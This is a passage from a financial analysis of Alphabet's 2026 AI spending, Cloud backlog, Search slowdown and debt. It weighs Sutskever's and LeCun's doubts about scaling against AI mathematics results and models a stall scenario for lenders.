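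In July, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that existing customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%. Cloud's backlog also grew in the third quarter, even as Cloud recorded $30.7 billion of revenue. But the backlog is smaller than the $924.4 billion of purchase commitments that Alphabet had made by September. Some of those purchases are for Search, YouTube and Alphabet's own research, which customer contracts don't cover.

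### How much of the growth comes from AI

Alphabet does not report AI revenue separately. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said on the October call that growth had come from both AI and ordinary cloud services (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). The two are hard to separate because a customer that builds an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, also buys storage, databases and general computing power.

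Some of the growth comes from TPU systems that customers have been buying since the second quarter for their own buildings, so it is not a return on Alphabet's data centres. Kurian called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to third-quarter growth but gave no figure. Alphabet records most of the revenue from each system at once. For the agreements it had signed by July, it expects to record most of the revenue in 2027, which could make that year's growth look stronger than the demand for rented capacity. Cloud's revenue has also included that of the security company Wiz since March.

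AI could either raise or lower Search revenue. Search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 17% in the second and 19% in the first. Analysts had expected 15%. If growth had stayed at 17%, Search would have brought in about $2.8 billion more. Kataria notes that management warned in July of tougher comparisons with the previous year and a drag from exchange rates, so AI may not account for the whole slowdown.

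The number of searches grew at its fastest annual rate in five years, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet’s Record Intraday Market-Value Loss Puts AI Mode Monetization in Focus* (2026). Yet growth in paid clicks, mostly clicks on ads in Search, slowed from 13% to 8% between the second and third quarters. Kitson attributes the weakness in Search to declining traffic caused by AI summaries, but that seems inconsistent with the rise in searches. A likelier explanation is that people click on fewer ads per search when Google answers their questions directly, or that the additional searches are ones advertisers pay little for. Either would be a problem for Alphabet, since answering more questions costs money even if nobody clicks on an ad.

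### Dependence on a few AI companies

Pichai described demand for Cloud as diversified across customers, regions and industries. Kurian counted more than 100 significant TPU customers. A handful of customers could still account for most of the money, and Alphabet does not publish customers' shares of the backlog.

The backlog grew by more than $220 billion in the first quarter, almost four times Cloud's revenue for all of 2025, which suggests that some contracts are very large. The new definition, which includes contracts of a year or less, can explain only a fraction of this growth, because such contracts could hardly add more than about a year's revenue. AI developers are the most likely source of much of the rest, because few other companies need so much computing power.

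Alphabet owns stakes in some of these developers, including Anthropic. If it invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on Google Cloud, Cloud records $10 billion of revenue, but Alphabet has only got its own money back, less the cost of providing the service. Alphabet profits if its stake gains value or the AI company later pays from its own sales. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet invested $22.1 billion in private companies, while Cloud's revenue grew by $18.9 billion. Much of that money probably went to things other than Google Cloud, and start-ups can take years to spend what they raise. Still, the investments are large enough that they could have paid for a noticeable part of Cloud's growth.

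Alphabet could lose both revenue and the value of its stake if one of these companies struggled, as it could with Crux AI, the joint venture with Blackstone.

### Depreciation still to come

Alphabet has not yet started depreciating the $145.3 billion of assets that were not in service at the end of September. If those assets have the same mix and useful lives as in the break-even test, they will add about $17 billion a year to depreciation, equal to 11% of annualized third-quarter operating profit.

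If half of that charge fell on Cloud, in line with its share of Alphabet's machine-learning capacity, Cloud's third-quarter profit would have been about $8.9 billion instead of $11.1 billion, and its margin 29% instead of 36%. That profit would still have been about two and a half times what Cloud made a year earlier. The estimate is too pessimistic because it assumes the new equipment earns nothing.

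Ashkenazi warned in April that depreciation and running costs such as energy would keep putting pressure on profits. In October, Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, said AI spending had previously hurt only Alphabet's cash flow, "but this quarter it started showing up in profits too" (Wheatley, 2026, *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*).

The accounts only partly support this. Excluding the October fines and the second-quarter damages in the PriceRunner case, Alphabet's operating margin fell from 35.3% to 32.6% between the second and third quarters. Depreciation explains about a quarter of the drop. Rented computing capacity probably explains some more, since management said in July that it would reduce the third-quarter margin. The rent is also a cost of AI, but a more temporary one if Alphabet can replace the rented capacity with its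 own.

### How investors responded

In July, Alphabet's shares fell even though it had beaten forecasts for revenue and Cloud profit. They fell much further in October, when it left its 2026 spending forecast unchanged. Class A shares dropped 12.6% on 29 October, their worst day since Google went public in 2004. *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026) linked the loss to concern about AI spending. Four in five S&P 500 stocks rose that day, so investors were reacting to Alphabet more than to the economy.

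Alphabet's third-quarter results were its first miss on both revenue and earnings in almost four years, according to Wheatley. Operating profit was $40.6 billion, while analysts had expected $43.2 billion. Capital expenditure was also below expectations, at $51.4 billion compared with a forecast of $55.1 billion.

By a rough calculation, the profit shortfall would explain only about half of the fall in Alphabet's market value, even if it persisted. Before the fall, investors were paying about 30 times Alphabet's yearly profit, excluding gains and losses on its shareholdings. If operating profit stayed $2.6 billion a quarter below expectations, after-tax profit would be about $8 billion a year lower, which at that multiple would reduce its value by around $250 billion. The other half must mean that investors expected less growth or would pay less for each dollar of profit.

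Luke Lango, a technology analyst, thought investors were wrong to sell over a paper loss on Alphabet's stake in SpaceX. That loss explains the fall in net income, but not the miss in operating profit. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives considered Cloud's growth more important than the weakness in Search, but most shareholders evidently disagreed that week. Kitson reports that Alphabet's shares fell by almost 19% over October, and early on 29 October they traded about a fifth below the price in the June share sale.

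Bond investors reacted more calmly than shareholders. They asked for higher spreads in November but kept lending, and the dollar note due in 2031 held steady on the day of the euro sale. Lenders need Alphabet to stay solvent, while shareholders had also paid for fast growth.

### Is a shortage of capacity enough?

Alphabet has responded to the doubts by saying that it can't build fast enough to meet demand. In July, Pichai said the company was still "supply constrained". Its model services for developers were processing about 22 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models read and write) per minute, up from 16 billion three months before. If customers are waiting, construction is delaying returns, rather than weak demand. Management told analysts that it would keep investing as long as projects met its return thresholds, according to Kataria, but Alphabet has not published those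 thresholds.

Alphabet's behaviour supports the claim of a shortage. It rents capacity from other cloud companies for more than its own capacity costs, which would make no sense if its data centres were half empty. Cloud's margin also widened slightly in the third quarter, to 36.2%, although management had expected it to come under pressure. A company cutting prices to fill its servers would normally see its margin shrink.

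But a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence about prices in 2028, when Alphabet and its competitors will have finished much of what they are building now. Fortune describes a wider fear that AI will produce less profit and productivity than its backers hope. If that happens, some of today's customers will be unable to keep paying for the computing power they use, especially those that depend on investors' money. Usage is also a poor guide to revenue. Token volume grew by about 38% in the second quarter, while Cloud's revenue grew by 24% from the quarter before.

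The break-even test depends heavily on prices. Suppose the equipment from one year's spending earns $80 billion of revenue and has $40 billion of running costs, just enough to break even. If prices fall by 20% and customers use no more than before, revenue drops to $64 billion, leaving $24 billion after running costs. That would cover depreciation but leave nothing for lenders or shareholders. Alphabet would need higher usage or lower running costs to make up the difference, even with every server in use.

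## The argument that current AI methods are reaching their limits

Prices could also fall because the models stop improving. In February, Buntz discussed Alphabet's borrowing alongside warnings from Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun that generative AI "may be running out of steam". Sutskever thinks that larger versions of today's systems won't learn as well as people do, and that AI needs new research. LeCun instead thinks that large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting text, are the wrong route to human-level intelligence.

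### Sutskever's doubts about scale

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that from about 2020 to 2025 companies improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Companies preferred this to research because more data and computing power reliably produced a better model, while research might produce nothing. But the data is finite, and companies now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from its scores. Sutskever said the field was back in an age of research, "just with big computers", and doubted that 100 times more scale would transform AI.

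Pre-training roughly follows a power law. If *L* is a model's prediction error, *C* is the computing power used to train it, and *k* and *α* are constants, then

*L* = *k* / *C*^*α*.

With an *α* of 0.05, chosen for illustration, ten times more computing power cuts the error by 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times more. The error keeps falling, but each improvement takes far more computing power than the last. Even a small improvement can be valuable if it lets a model finish a job it used to fail.

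Sutskever's deeper complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are bad at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. He compared them to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours, wins, and then has a worse career than a classmate who practised for 100 hours.

In the interview, Sutskever expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", while still improving. A few days later, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing gains and would not stall, though something important would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). Buntz's phrase fits the interview better than the clarification, which Sutskever had made more than two months before Buntz wrote.

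Sutskever said little about his alternative. He expected better use of value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, whereas a model trained only on final scores gets no feedback until the game ends. But he thought value functions would only speed up learning. He had ideas about the underlying problem of generalisation but declined to discuss them. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to 20 years.

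In July 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a deal to increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". By then SSI had raised more than $7 billion but had not released a notable model or research paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Nvidia saw some of SSI's research before investing, but outsiders could not judge it.

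### LeCun's case against language models

In *EP20* (2025), a December interview, LeCun dismissed the plan to reach superintelligence by training LLMs on more data and adjusting them afterwards: "It's just never going to work." He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. According to Quartz, he left Meta in November 2025 and now chairs a start-up called AMI Labs.

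His alternative is a world model. As he explained in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), such a system takes the present state of the world and an action it might take, and predicts the next state:

next state = *f*(present state, action).

A robot with a good *f* could predict which ways of moving a full glass would spill the water and choose one that wouldn't. AMI Labs wants its models to predict an abstract description of the outcome, such as "the glass tips over", instead of every pixel of the splash. The models would learn from video, audio and scientific data as well as text.

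In his Brown lecture in April 2026, LeCun also said the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the expectation that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence, which he called "complete BS". His criticism applies to investments that depend on human-level AI. Alphabet's investment doesn't have to depend on it, because the new revenue in the break-even test could come from a good programming assistant as well as from a general intelligence. LeCun accepts that today's models are useful and have a market, as he told Gamble in *AI for the Real World*.

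In July, LeCun still considered LLMs a dead end, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* summarized his September talk as an argument that language alone will never let AI master the physical world. He is also cautious about how soon his own approach will succeed. At Brown he said that within five years, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced they were on a good path.

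Both men run companies that benefit if investors believe them, just as Alphabet benefits if investors believe that demand will keep growing. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who has his own start-up, also considers LLMs limited and says they amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

### What models did in 2026

AI's progress in mathematics over the year counted against the argument that current methods were reaching their limits. In mid-2025, according to Fortune (2026), it was a milestone for AI to solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. The Decoder reports that mathematicians adapted the technique within a week to disprove another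 major conjecture. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, followed in July.

OpenAI then turned to theoretical computer science. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) described reading a batch of its results in August and finding a problem he had spent a couple of years on in graduate school. On 6 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate solutions. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

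Google's results are more directly relevant to the value of computing power. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and that its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reported that a team of AI agents using Gemini 4 proved one case of the conjecture, which is in number theory, in December with guidance from a mathematician.

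These results contradict any claim that the methods of early 2026 were near their limits. They also count against the comparison with the over-practised student, because a model can't be trained on a construction that doesn't exist yet. They are consistent with Sutskever's clarification that scaling would keep working.

The August results don't settle whether models generalise as well as people. Mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because proofs can be checked automatically, whereas most paid work has no such clear score. After the results, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics", as quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge. The results affect LeCun's claim even less, because a proof requires no understanding of how physical objects behave.

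The results also do not show that capability leads to profit. Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever about three weeks after the Unique Games proof. Theorems earn little money, and many of the year's best-known results came from Alphabet's competitors.

### From a technical limit to a bad debt

Even if Sutskever was right in his interview and progress slows sharply, the slowdown would make Alphabet's debt unwise only if demand for computing power fell short of what Alphabet is building, or if a new method made its chips nearly useless. The losses would also have to be large enough to strain a company that can now carry its debt easily.

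Demand for chips could hold up even if AI progress stalls, because companies use them both to train models and to run finished ones (inference). Alphabet doesn't publish the split. If 30% of its AI capacity went to training and a stall halved that share, 15% of the capacity would fall idle, and a 21% rise in inference would fill it. Developers' token volume on Alphabet's models grew by nearly twice that percentage in the second quarter of 2026. Sutskever told Patel that much of his rivals' computing power, and the big loans behind it, was for inference.

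Alphabet is more exposed than this suggests, because the AI developers among its cloud customers depend on funding from investors who expect better models. If investors stopped expecting them, these customers could cut back on training and inference at once.

A stall in model progress would probably hurt prices more than usage. As long as models improve quickly, the company with the best one can charge extra for it. If models stopped improving, competitors a year behind would catch up in about a year, and customers would choose mainly on price. Sutskever thought AI companies could still make "stupendous revenue", but "maybe not profits", because they would struggle to set themselves apart.

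The danger from a new method is harder to judge. New ideas often need little computing power at first. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom, ran on two GPUs. He also noted that no experiment in the paper introducing the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, used more than 64. Building the best possible system from an idea takes far more computing power, which is presumably why SSI wanted ten times as much.

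But SSI is getting that capacity from Nvidia. It previously relied mainly on Google's TPUs, according to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*. SSI did its early research on TPUs, which suggests that its method can run on them, so the move looks more like a lost customer than proof that Alphabet's chips are unsuitable. Alphabet is also an investor in SSI, which would offset a little of the harm to Alphabet if SSI succeeded.

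A better method could also reduce the number of chips the industry needs. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, August 2026), which was based partly on rumour, raised this possibility. It described a model that keeps learning as it reads by changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. But today one copy of a model can serve many customers because its weights are fixed. If each customer's version learned different things, data centres might need more memory and chips to run them all.

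Timing gives Alphabet some protection. Sutskever forecasts that AI that learns like a human will arrive between about 2030 and 2045. If Alphabet buys $120 billion of servers in the middle of 2026, it will have depreciated all but about $30 billion of their cost by the end of 2030. Servers bought closer to the breakthrough would be at greater risk. Buildings and power connections should remain useful for any method that runs on computers.

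If the chips became worthless, Alphabet would lose their full price whether it had bought them with borrowed money or its own, so the debt would not be the main mistake. Borrowing adds fixed payments, and it becomes dangerous when the company can't meet them.

### What a stall would do to Alphabet

In a severe case, competition would cut Google Cloud's revenue by 30% from its third-quarter rate, or about $37 billion a year, with no savings in running costs. That would wipe out more than four-fifths of Cloud's operating profit. Meanwhile, equipment under construction would come into use and add $17 billion a year to depreciation.

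| $bn a year | Third-quarter rate | Stall |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit before depreciation | 196 | 159 |
| Depreciation | 34 | 51 |
| Operating profit | 162 | 108 |
| Interest on all notes sold by November | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Operating profit divided by interest | 26 | 17 |

Shareholders would lose a third of their operating profit. Investors would probably also pay less for each dollar of profit, because they would no longer expect fast growth. After the October fall, Alphabet's shares cost about 26 times its yearly profit, excluding gains and losses on shareholdings. If that multiple dropped to 20 as operating profit fell by a third, the company would lose about half its market value. Alphabet would owe its lenders the same interest and would still earn 17 times that amount.

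Writing down obsolete chips would widen the difference. A $100 billion write-down would erase most of a year's operating profit in the stall, but it would use no cash and not breach the notes' terms, because the notes have no financial covenants.

Alphabet could cut some costs quickly:

- Fewer training runs would save electricity and free chips for customers.
- It could stop approving new buildings and let its contracts for rented computing capacity run out.
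- It could buy fewer stakes in private companies, apart from the funding it has already promised.
- It could suspend its dividends, which cost about $12 billion a year.

Alphabet has no buybacks left to cut. Depreciation on existing servers would continue, but Alphabet has already spent that money. Interest, rent and orders would strain its finances. If Alphabet had to pay all the rent on its leases that have not yet commenced and on the data centres it backstops, spread over 15 years, it would owe about $12 billion a year, nearly twice the interest on its notes. Operating profit in the stall would be about six times that rent and interest combined.

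Orders are the larger problem. After tax savings, the lost Cloud revenue would reduce operating cash flow from about $175 billion in 2026 to roughly $145 billion. In June, Alphabet had $200.7 billion of short-term orders and similar obligations. If it had to honour that amount each year and kept paying dividends, it would be about $67 billion short annually. The $155.4 billion of cash and interest-bearing securities it held in June would cover that shortfall for a little over two years.

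That estimate is pessimistic. Some of the orders are for energy and other running costs that operating cash flow already includes, and others are for parts that Alphabet will resell. Alphabet could also renegotiate with suppliers or sell its SpaceX shares. Still, paying for the orders could use up Alphabet's reserve long before the company struggled to pay interest. Alphabet would be at real risk of default only if the stall lasted for years, the orders could not be reduced and nobody would lend it more.

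Bondholders who had to sell early could lose money much sooner, because investors would probably demand higher spreads.

For Alphabet's lenders, a stall in AI may be less of a risk than rapid progress by a competitor. Most of Alphabet's profit comes from advertising, and a competitor that drew users away from Google would put more of the cash that pays the interest at risk than chatbots that stopped improving, which would be less of a threat to Search.
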